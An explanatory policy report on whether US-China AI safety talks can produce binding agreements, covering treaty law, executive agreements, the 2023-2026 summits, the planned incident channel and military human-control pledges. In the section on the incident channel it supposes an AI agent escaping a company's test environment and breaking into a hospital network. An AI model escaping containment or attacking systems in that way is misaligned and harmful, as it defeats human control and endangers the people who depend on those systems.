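# Can US-China talks on AI safety produce binding agreements, and should they?

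## What would make an agreement binding

The United States and China, the world's two leading AI powers, are holding formal talks on AI safety, meaning the prevention of serious harm from AI through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Their officials first met on the subject in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Observers disagree on whether the talks can produce obligations and whether they should. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for something narrower. Senator Maria Cantwell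 and 16 colleagues want a formal agreement with technical means of enforcing it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* (September 2026). Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

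Washington calls the talks the SI Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Other writers use that term only for AI far more capable than humans.

### Legal force and practical force

"Binding" has a legal sense and a practical one, and a promise can have either without the other.

An agreement is legally binding if both states intend it to create obligations under international law. A political commitment, by contrast, is a public promise between governments that carries no legal obligation. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so titling a document "joint statement" or "agreement" does not determine whether it is binding. China has joined the convention.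 The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts much of it as customary law.

The United States uses a more detailed test, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). The parties must intend to be legally bound. The regulation's example of a document with only political weight is the Final Act of the Helsinki conference on European security. The wording must also be precise enough to tell whether a state has kept its word, which a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" is not. Intent matters more than precision, since Articles 55 and 56 of the United Nations Charter are about as vague and are still binding. State Department lawyers make the decision, and they seem unlikely to find an obligation in Trump's November 2026 announcement that he and Xi would "do some joint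 guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that the announcement came with no details of what the guardrails were or how they would apply.

Even an oral agreement can pass the American test, though the agency that made it must then write it down. This matters for the leaders' understanding, reached the same month, that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, because VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement from the talks. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that no major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved". Treaty lawyers use "shall" for a duty, so "should" points towards a political commitment,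 though a television interview is weak evidence.

An agreement has practical force when the other side notices a breach and the violator is penalized for it. Noticing a breach depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. The penalty has to come mostly from the other party, because China does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, the United States withdrew its own acceptance in the 1980s, and either can veto a resolution of the UN Security Council. The injured state can retaliate by no longer keeping its own half of the agreement or by taking something away elsewhere. It could cut off chip sales, for instance, if the two countries had already tied AI safety to chips. Negotiators call this kind of tie linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another.

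A treaty may be legally binding and still restrain nobody if it bans something that happens inside a closed data centre. A political promise to answer a hotline is not legally binding, but the first call will show whether it is kept. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding, so its practical force is doubtful whatever its legal status.

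If one state breaches a legally binding agreement, the other has lawful grounds to suspend its own duties. Such an agreement also usually sets out how a state may leave, and it gives a legislature specific terms to write into law.

### The American routes

Suppose the US and Chinese governments each promised to make sure that, before a company in their country releases a frontier model (an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far), someone has tested whether it helps people build biological weapons. Before the release, each government would also tell the other that the test had taken place. The main worry is terrorists and other non-state actors, and both governments have reason to share it. An American president could make that promise in four legal forms.

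For a **treaty**, the president's negotiators sign a text and the president sends it to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings and drafts a resolution of consent, often with conditions. Two thirds of the senators present must vote for it, so if all 100 attend, it needs 67 votes and 34 senators can block the bioweapons promise. The president can ratify the treaty only after that vote, and it enters into force once China has completed its own approval process. Cantwell's letter had 17 signatures, and signing a letter is much easier than voting for a treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

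A **congressional-executive agreement** is an executive agreement that Congress authorises or approves by ordinary legislation, before or after signature. A president can conclude an executive agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, and it is equally binding under international law. The legislation needs a majority in each house, and in practice usually 60 senators to end debate. American trade agreements have mostly been approved this way, and so was the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles. This route is attractive for the bioweapons promise because a single statute could approve the agreement and order the companies to run the tests.

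The State Department believes a statute can authorize an agreement without mentioning it. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reviewed the legal authorities that the department has published since late 2023 and found that it relied most often on statutes, including some that give no explicit power to conclude agreements. The department cited a law that appropriated money for flood control on the Columbia River as one authority for an agreement with Canada. A president who wanted a quick agreement on AI testing might look for a similar statute.

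He might also rely on an older treaty, which the department accepts as another source of authority. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, to which both countries belong, already obliges each state to prevent the development of such weapons on its territory, and he could present the testing promise as a way to carry out that obligation. But when the Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement with Japan on similar grounds, it relied partly on the fact that the Senate had known the agreement was coming when it approved the underlying treaty. The Senate of the 1970s did not have language models in mind when it approved the convention, which weakens the argument.

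**A sole executive agreement** rests only on the president's authority under Article II of the Constitution. The department has cited nothing else for a security agreement with Ukraine and for agreements on the status of American forces in Ecuador and Paraguay. The extent of this power is uncertain. Article II makes the president commander-in-chief but doesn't mention executive agreements, and the Supreme Court has clearly upheld the power mainly for settling claims against foreign governments. The president could sign the bioweapons promise in this form at a summit and bind the United States that day. But he could safely promise only what his own agencies will do, for example that a federal laboratory will test any model a company hands over, and his signature would not require the company to hand one over. If the promise starts to look like arms control, another obstacle is a 1961 statute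 that bars the executive from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or new legislation. It is unclear from the statute whether a frontier model is an armament.

In **a political commitment**, the two leaders state only that they intend to see models tested. No legislature votes on it, breaking it is not unlawful, and the next president may drop it without notice. The United States has praised such instruments for their flexibility and has already used one for AI, a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI that the State Department treats as non-binding. Such a commitment can still have effects if officials act on it and companies go along.

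### What the president must report

Congress learns of agreements it did not vote on through the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972. The act covered only executive agreements until 2022, when an amendment added "qualifying non-binding instruments". Each month, the Secretary of State must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a list of international agreements and qualifying instruments, with the text of each and the legal authority for it. The State Department must also publish most of these texts at least every 120 days. A non-binding instrument qualifies if one could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member of either committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used that power to request the arrangements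 with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the administration supplied the text.

The act has gaps for the kinds of understandings that the US and China tend to reach on AI. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, papers that record the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials mostly do not go to Congress if the government publishes them within 30 days. *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), in which the White House published the September outcomes within days, looks like such a paper. The act also exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. This exemption could well cover the memorandum on military crisis communications that the two sides agreed in September to sign, if it turns out to be non-binding. Binding oral agreements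 must be put in writing, but the act has no such explicit rule for non-binding oral promises.

Congress would receive the text of the bioweapons promise if it were an executive agreement. If it were a line in a published summit statement, Congress probably would not receive it unless a senior committee member asked. In either case, the act gives Congress information but no veto, and an agreement remains valid even if it is not reported.

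### China's procedure

In China, the State Council, which is the cabinet, concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. Under a 1990 law, these include political treaties and any that conflict with existing Chinese law. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval or a simple filing. The bioweapons promise might need ratification, depending on how formal the two sides made it and whether China had to change its statutes. Either way, the Communist Party leadership controls each of these bodies, so the uncertainty on the Chinese side is almost entirely about what the leadership wants rather than how the Standing Committee would vote.

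### Leaving an agreement

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a state to leave even a binding agreement in the way the text provides, or with the other party's consent. If the text doesn't cover withdrawal, a state can withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give twelve months' notice. If one side commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the agreement.

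In practice, the United States can leave a treaty much more easily than it can join one. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, senators sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw the case out without ruling on who has the power to end treaties. Presidents have continued to withdraw from treaties on their own. A treaty on bioweapons testing could therefore end on one president's notice, even though it took 67 Senate votes to approve. A statute requiring companies to test would stay in force until Congress repealed it, unless Congress had tied it to the agreement. The statute would probably do more than the treaty to make the promise outlast an administration.

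Notice periods still give the other side time to adjust, though in AI a new generation of models can arrive within six months.

### From states to companies

The parties to an agreement would be the US and Chinese governments, not companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. If an American company released an untested model, the United States might breach the agreement, but the company would have broken no law unless a domestic rule required the test.

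Ratifying a treaty does not always supply that rule. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes legislation to carry them out, and that the president cannot give them that effect by order. The nearest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate consented to in 1997. American chemical companies had no legal duty under it to file declarations and admit international inspectors until Congress passed a law in 1998. The bioweapons promise would need a similar law defining the models it covered and the penalty for skipping the test. Existing powers might provide some of the authority needed. Export controls, which require licences for, or forbid, sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, already bind American companies directly. But Congress wrote the underlying law to govern exports,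 and using it to require tests before a model's release at home would stretch it beyond that purpose.

Chinese rules issued in 2023 already require companies that offer certain generative AI services to the public to complete a security assessment. The government could add a bioweapons test by administrative order, but it might not enforce the test.

### Four kinds of content

How much an agreement restrains a state depends at least as much on its content as on its legal form. Four kinds of content come up in the debate, ranging from least to most restrictive.

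Notification agreements restrict states the least. Each state tells the other about certain events, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign infrastructure, and otherwise does as it likes. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The planned incident channel is one of these measures, but even it needs careful drafting. Stephen Wu, an investor, told the news agency AFP, in comments carried by The Straits Times, that the real questions were whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. In the bioweapons case, each state would warn the other when a released model turned out to give dangerous help.

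Limits on use bar a state from doing certain things with AI but leave it free to build whatever it wants. The understanding on human control of military decisions is one example. A promise not to use AI to design biological weapons would be another, though it would add little to existing law, since the Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons.

Testing before release is a heavier commitment, because it reaches into private companies and can delay a product. Bessent said before the November meeting that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Exchanging practices would not oblige either government to ensure that any model is tested. The promise followed through this section does create a duty to test, though a company could still release a model that failed. A duty to withhold failing models would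 prevent that, but would burden the company much more. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

Limits on development are the most restrictive kind. They would cap or halt the training of more capable models, perhaps with a ceiling on compute. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it can be measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A state that accepted such a limit would give up part of the capability it is competing for, so it would want to be very sure that its rival had done the same. This is also the kind of limit that Trump's remark about brakes most clearly rules out.

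## What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2023

The two governments have so far stayed at the least restrictive end of that range. Under Joe Biden they held one round of AI talks and agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons. Under Trump they have announced a dialogue and an incident channel and, according to the American account, reached an understanding about military decisions. None of this appears to be legally binding. The evidence that both sides made these promises is also much stronger for some than for others, and it is weakest for the most striking one, from November 2026.

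### One round in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House wrote afterwards that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the governments, and Beijing listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results. The leaders did not announce a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, which press reports before the summit had predicted. The two governments held their first talks on AI six months later.

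US and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Washington sent officials who worked on technology: Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He was a diplomat who managed relations with the United States, and AI was one of many issues he handled. Officials from China's technology ministries came with him and brought some expertise.

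The two sides also wanted different things from the meeting. American officials had told reporters beforehand that they expected no joint statement and would not negotiate over measures to protect US technology, chiefly the export controls on chips. They wanted to compare views of the risks, and they raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation protested the American restrictions and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum. Each government then published its own summary, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

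It is hard to say how much the choice of delegates mattered, but it probably reflected the disagreement more than it caused it. Even if Beijing had sent a team of AI engineers, its main grievance would still have been chips, and the Americans had ruled out bargaining over chips before they arrived. The coming American election also gave Beijing a reason to wait.

The two governments cooperated more smoothly at the United Nations, where each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. Those resolutions are recommendations to all states and do not bind either government.

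### The sentence on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it in May 2024, so what was new in Lima was China's agreement.

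The promise requires only that a person make the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could still let AI interpret early-warning data, rank targets or even recommend a launch. Neither government explained how the other would check compliance, and neither is likely to open its nuclear command system to a rival. The promise also required little change, since neither country was known to be planning to hand launch decisions to a machine. It is still the clearest joint position the two have taken on military AI, because each put it in writing.

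### The Beijing summit and the road to Washington

The official dialogue lapsed after the change of administration, although Xi mentioned AI as a possible area of cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025. The two presidents discussed AI guardrails at their Beijing summit in May 2026 but signed nothing on the subject, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The summit did lead to charters for a bilateral Board of Trade and Board of Investment, according to The Korea Times.

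Bessent suggested a "protocol" to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from non-state actors. It was still only an idea four months later, when he said after the September summit that future discussions could cover protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. These are the most concrete topics any official has proposed for the talks, but neither government has published a draft.

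Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the trade negotiations, in New York on Sunday 20 September to prepare for Xi's visit. They discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026), an AFP report carried by eNCA. The two men are much closer in role than the Geneva delegates were, and both outrank those delegates. Because both are economic officials, someone with technical knowledge will have to define what counts as an AI incident.

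Before the summit, Trump did not sound ready to negotiate limits. He said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi instead spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI development under human control.

### Two texts from September

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House published a fact sheet on the outcomes, and Beijing published its own list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The AI passages in the two documents are almost the same.

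| | American text, as quoted by The Korea Times | Chinese text, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
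| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for "SI incidents"; no date | Both agree to establish one for "AI incidents"; no date |
| Name | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout; no agreement on a name |

Such similar wording suggests that officials negotiated the passage together, but they promised very little in it. Two governments can "exchange views" for years without settling anything, and the only deadline is for the next meeting. Unlike "in November", "by November" would allow an earlier meeting, but nobody seems to have treated the difference as important.

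Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments apparently thought one had already taken place. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, presumably the Bessent-He meeting. Yeni Şafak called the November talks inaugural. The Geneva talks came before both, so "first" can only mean the first under Trump.

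Only the incident channel would give officials something new to do. Its supporters compare it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test environment and broke into an American hospital network, the September texts would not settle whether Beijing should call Washington, how soon, or whether the duty would begin before anyone had traced the agent to China. A government that stayed silent could therefore deny breaking any promise.

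Beijing's statement also said that the two armed forces are to conclude a planned memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible". The published description of the memorandum has no AI clause, but the two sides would presumably use any line the memorandum creates to communicate during a military crisis that began with an AI error.

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Joint prevention would be a bigger undertaking than exchanging views, and it is missing from the eight points that China itself published. An Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs.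 It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

### The dispute over the name

The White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's Foreign Ministry politely avoided either accepting the term or contradicting the president. It replied that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "AI".

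The quarrel is trivial, although a binding text would need a single, defined term. More importantly, the White House announced an agreement between the two presidents that Beijing did not confirm when it had the chance. That is a good reason to be cautious about the November results, most of which only American officials have reported.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. VOA reported that Trump, speaking at APEC, opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence but added that "we have to watch it".

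Bessent gave the fullest account of what the two presidents had agreed. In an interview with the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and then that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times. The first rule is wider, and would require a person to approve each shot by an air-defence battery that now selects and fires at incoming missiles by itself. Under the second, either army could send out a swarm of drones that choose their own targets, so long as an officer had ordered the operation. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, raised the same question of whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack.

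Human approval may also mean little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He said China's army wants AI because it speeds up decisions.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives Beijing's version. In it, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He did not mention military operations, which is consistent with VOA's finding that no written statement contained the pledge. Xinhua presented the sentence as Xi's own view and used the phrase "the two sides agreed" only for a plan to develop the overall relationship.

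The leaders probably did say something like this to each other. Bessent was with Trump at the start of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and the idea fits both Xi's published words and the Lima statement. But there is no sign that China accepts either version of Bessent's wording. The Shenzhen promise would cover far more weapons than the narrow one both governments put in writing at Lima, and so far the only source for it is one official's television interview.

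Trump's own claim of "joint guardrails" was broader and vaguer. He made it at a White House briefing on 20 November, explaining that super intelligence "may be too super", according to an NPR report carried by KJZZ. NPR called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and noted that he was under pressure at home over a growing number of technology outages. At the same briefing he said "Whoever wins SI wins", which Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quoted from CBS News.

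The idea of minimum guardrails comes from an NBC interview in which Trump said he and Xi thought it a good thing to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credited Reuters. Both phrases are therefore authentic, but neither has yet been defined. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage the risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. Trump's two remarks at the briefing fit that reading better than they fit any plan to limit development.

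Trump and Xi also met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen, where the three declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. The accounts in Global Times and KJZZ mention no clause repeating the sentence agreed in Lima and adding Russia to it, though the declaration would have been an obvious place for one.

### Legal form and content

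Neither government appears to have said publicly what legal form any of these results takes, so the forms given below are inferences from the wording and setting.

| Result | Who put it in writing | Likely legal form | Kind of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023: start talks on AI | Both governments | Political commitment | Promise to talk |
| Geneva, May 2024: first round | Separate summaries | No agreement | Exchange of views |
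| Lima, November 2024: human control over nuclear use | Both governments | Political commitment | Limit on use |
| Beijing, May 2026: discussion of guardrails | No signed text | No agreement | None settled |
| Washington, September 2026: AI dialogue | Both governments | Political commitment | Promise to talk |
| Washington, September 2026: incident channel | Both governments | Political commitment | Notification |
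| Washington, September 2026: military crisis memorandum | China's list of outcomes | Depends on the final text | Confidence-building; terms unpublished |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans in major military decisions | Neither government | Political commitment at most | Limit on use |
| Shenzhen, November 2026: "joint guardrails" | Neither government | Stated intention | Unknown |

Nothing the two governments have agreed requires testing a model before its release or limits development. Either president could honour the sentence on nuclear weapons and the military pledge by instructing his own officials, without asking anything of AI companies.

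### After Shenzhen

The Straits Times noted just after the Shenzhen summit that the United States had not yet published its own account. By early December, no White House document on Shenzhen comparable to the September fact sheet had been found.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Korea Times had interpreted the September fact sheet as referring to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, and if their conversation there counts, the two sides met the deadline. There is no public record of a separate session between delegations. Bessent and He spoke by video earlier in November, but according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, the subject was American complaints about deliveries of rare earths, the minerals that China supplies for electronics and magnets. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working,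 and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen did not mention the channel or the dialogue. Officials may have made progress in private, and the channel had no deadline. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times (2026) on the day of the summit that working teams now had to turn the presidents' understandings into practice.

The next opportunity is the Group of 20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, cited a South China Morning Post report that Trump and Xi would discuss trade, AI regulation and Taiwan there. The article also reported that Washington had cut the wider group's agenda to trade, energy and finance. If so, any result on AI will come from the two presidents' own meeting. The article mentions no draft agreement.

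Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to adopt an AI "pact", which both Washington and Beijing would have to accept, at its summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* relays Politico reporting that suggests he will make no substantial move in Miami and will begin with private talks.

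## The case for letting the leading developer set the standards

None of these results obliges the United States to accept AI rules it did not write, and some American officials and analysts want to keep it that way. They argue that because American companies build the best systems, Washington should set the safety standards and leave China to follow. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent told CNBC that the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into AI and "roll those out to the world", according to AsiaOne. Avcioglu (2026) quoted him as saying in the same interview that the two countries could talk about AI "because we are in the lead".

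### Why the leader should write the rules

The company that trains the most capable model is usually the first to see what it can do, and its government can find out soon afterwards. In the spring of 2026 Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, exposed serious security flaws in software that banks and other businesses use. The Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to patch the flaws and planned to do the same with smaller banks, AsiaOne reported. It was also consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the similar models that Bessent expected next. None of this required China's agreement. A government whose companies were behind might first have learned of the flaws from an attack.

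The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that because the United States leads in AI, the risks found in American models will probably soon appear in adversaries' models too. American officials can therefore write the tests and prepare the defences before anyone else knows what to test for.

The second half of the argument is that other countries want the best systems, and when they buy American ones they get American safeguards too. A rival that wants a say in the rules can build something better. If Washington negotiates the rules with Beijing, it gives Beijing a say that Chinese companies have not earned in the market. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, made this argument in Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024). They wanted "democratic, market actors" to decide global AI norms, with American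 and allied regulators ready to punish Beijing for non-market behaviour. They expected Beijing to use safety talks to gain control over standards and easier access to American technology.

McBride and Thierer (2025) reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. They argue that people within a single country disagree about what a "safe" or "aligned" model is, so governments with opposed views of free speech are unlikely to agree. A treaty that limited what models can do might also limit what they can say, and other states could then press the United States to give up some First Amendment protection. They think dialogue with other countries is wise but object to formally binding constraints on American AI.

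Their point about definitions is a good argument against a treaty that requires AI to be "fair" or "aligned with human values", but a much weaker one against the bioweapons test described earlier. Washington and Beijing can agree that a chatbot should not teach people to make a pathogen even if they disagree about free speech.

Trump has gone further than either pair of analysts. In his APEC speech, he opposed "globalist regulation" and ruled out "anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" and said its "bad elements" needed careful management, but he did not say who should manage them. Xi has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization for this kind of work, but The Express Tribune (2025) reported that the United States has rejected efforts to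 regulate AI in international bodies. The work would therefore fall to American companies, with some help from their government.

### How a company's practice becomes a standard

If an American developer trains its model to refuse help with pathogens and checks the refusals before each release, how would that practice reach a university in Jakarta?

In the simplest case, an Indonesian university buys access to the developer's model. The model runs on the developer's servers, so it refuses the same requests in Jakarta as in Ohio, and no Indonesian official has to adopt a standard. But the practice spreads only as far as the developer's market share, because a user who dislikes the refusals can switch to another model.

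Suppliers of chips and cloud computing can add their own conditions. A cloud company can refuse to rent compute to customers who do not identify themselves or secure their systems. The Action Plan also proposes using location checks on advanced chips to make sure they are not in "countries of concern".

The Trump administration wants to sell all of this as a package. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), the executive order that accompanied the Action Plan, commits the United States to getting American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. It tells the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose exports that combine chips, cloud services, data systems, models and applications. Each proposal must name its target countries and comply with export controls. Selected packages get priority access to federal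 loans and guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. This support could make the American offer affordable to a country that might otherwise have bought Chinese equipment because it was cheap.

The package covers less of AI safety than the word "standards" suggests. The order requires measures for the "security and cybersecurity" of the models, and IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* quotes the Action Plan's aim that deals meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". Such requirements mostly protect a system from thieves and hackers. The order does not require a test of whether the model helps people build weapons, though the Commerce Department could presumably favour proposals that include one.

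The United States could also set standards through government purchasing. If American agencies bought only models that had passed a given test, developers would have a reason to run that test on the version they sell to everyone, since maintaining two versions costs money. Allied governments could copy the requirement into their own contracts.

A practice can also become a formal technical standard through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where engineers from many countries draft common methods. Companies with the most experience often supply the first draft. These standards are voluntary, but members of the World Trade Organization, including the United States and China, must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A method for testing models developed in a California laboratory could therefore become part of Indonesian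 or even Chinese regulations.

Setting international standards takes years of committee work with foreign delegates, and the administration has little patience for international bodies. The Action Plan says that several of them have promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies have influenced standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also tells American officials to use their position in the same bodies to promote American values. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* calls the administration's attitude to such institutions inconsistent and at times hostile, which makes it harder to win votes there.

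The last route is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the Action Plan, CAISI leads the government's work with developers to test whether frontier models pose cyber risks or could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden weaknesses, and it can already test open-weight Chinese models without asking Beijing. A bad result may put buyers off, but it does not oblige the developer to fix anything.

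### A privacy law and a reactor

Rules have spread this way before, although the best-known example came from the European Union, which did not lead in the technology. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Many of those companies found it easier to apply the rules everywhere than to run a separate system for Europe, and other governments copied parts of the regulation. China's 2021 privacy law resembles it in many places but restrains the state much less. McBride and Thierer mention this "Brussels Effect" as one pressure on American companies.

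The GDPR shows that one side can write a rule alone that influences even China. It gives less support to the idea that the leading developer sets the rules. Europe had few of the leading internet companies, but it had hundreds of millions of well-off customers and a law with large fines. The United States has the leading AI companies and a rich market of its own, but so far it has no comparable federal law on AI safety for others to copy. Even the European approach has limits, since some AI companies have kept models out of Europe, as McBride and Thierer point out.

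Westinghouse, an American company, was in a position closer to that of today's AI developers. Under a 2006 agreement with Washington, China put Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor at the centre of its nuclear programme. Over the next decade, according to de la Bruyère and Picarsic, entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical and design data from the company, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. De la Bruyère and Picarsic present this as a warning against cooperation. It is also a problem for a strategy of exporting the whole American stack, because China adopted Westinghouse's better product and the company still lost influence once China could build its own.

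Some of the safety engineering outlasted Westinghouse's influence. China's CAP1400 reactor is an enlarged AP1000 and keeps its passive cooling, which removes heat without powered pumps. AI safeguards may not carry over as well, because a developer can copy a model's capabilities without its refusals, whereas passive cooling is part of how the reactor works.

### How far ahead the United States is

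If Chinese companies can soon match American ones, Washington will have little time to use its lead to set the rules. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) noted that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated up to then.

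CAISI combines results from benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one measure of capability and tracks the best American and Chinese models over time. An eight-month lag means DeepSeek V4 could do roughly what the best American model could do in August 2025.

The figure covers only publicly released models. Either country may have better unreleased ones, so the true gap could be wider or narrower. An average can also hide a smaller gap in particular subjects, and a few subjects, above all hacking and biology, matter much more for AI safety than the rest. CAISI is also part of a government that is promoting American models abroad, which is a reason to want independent estimates as well.

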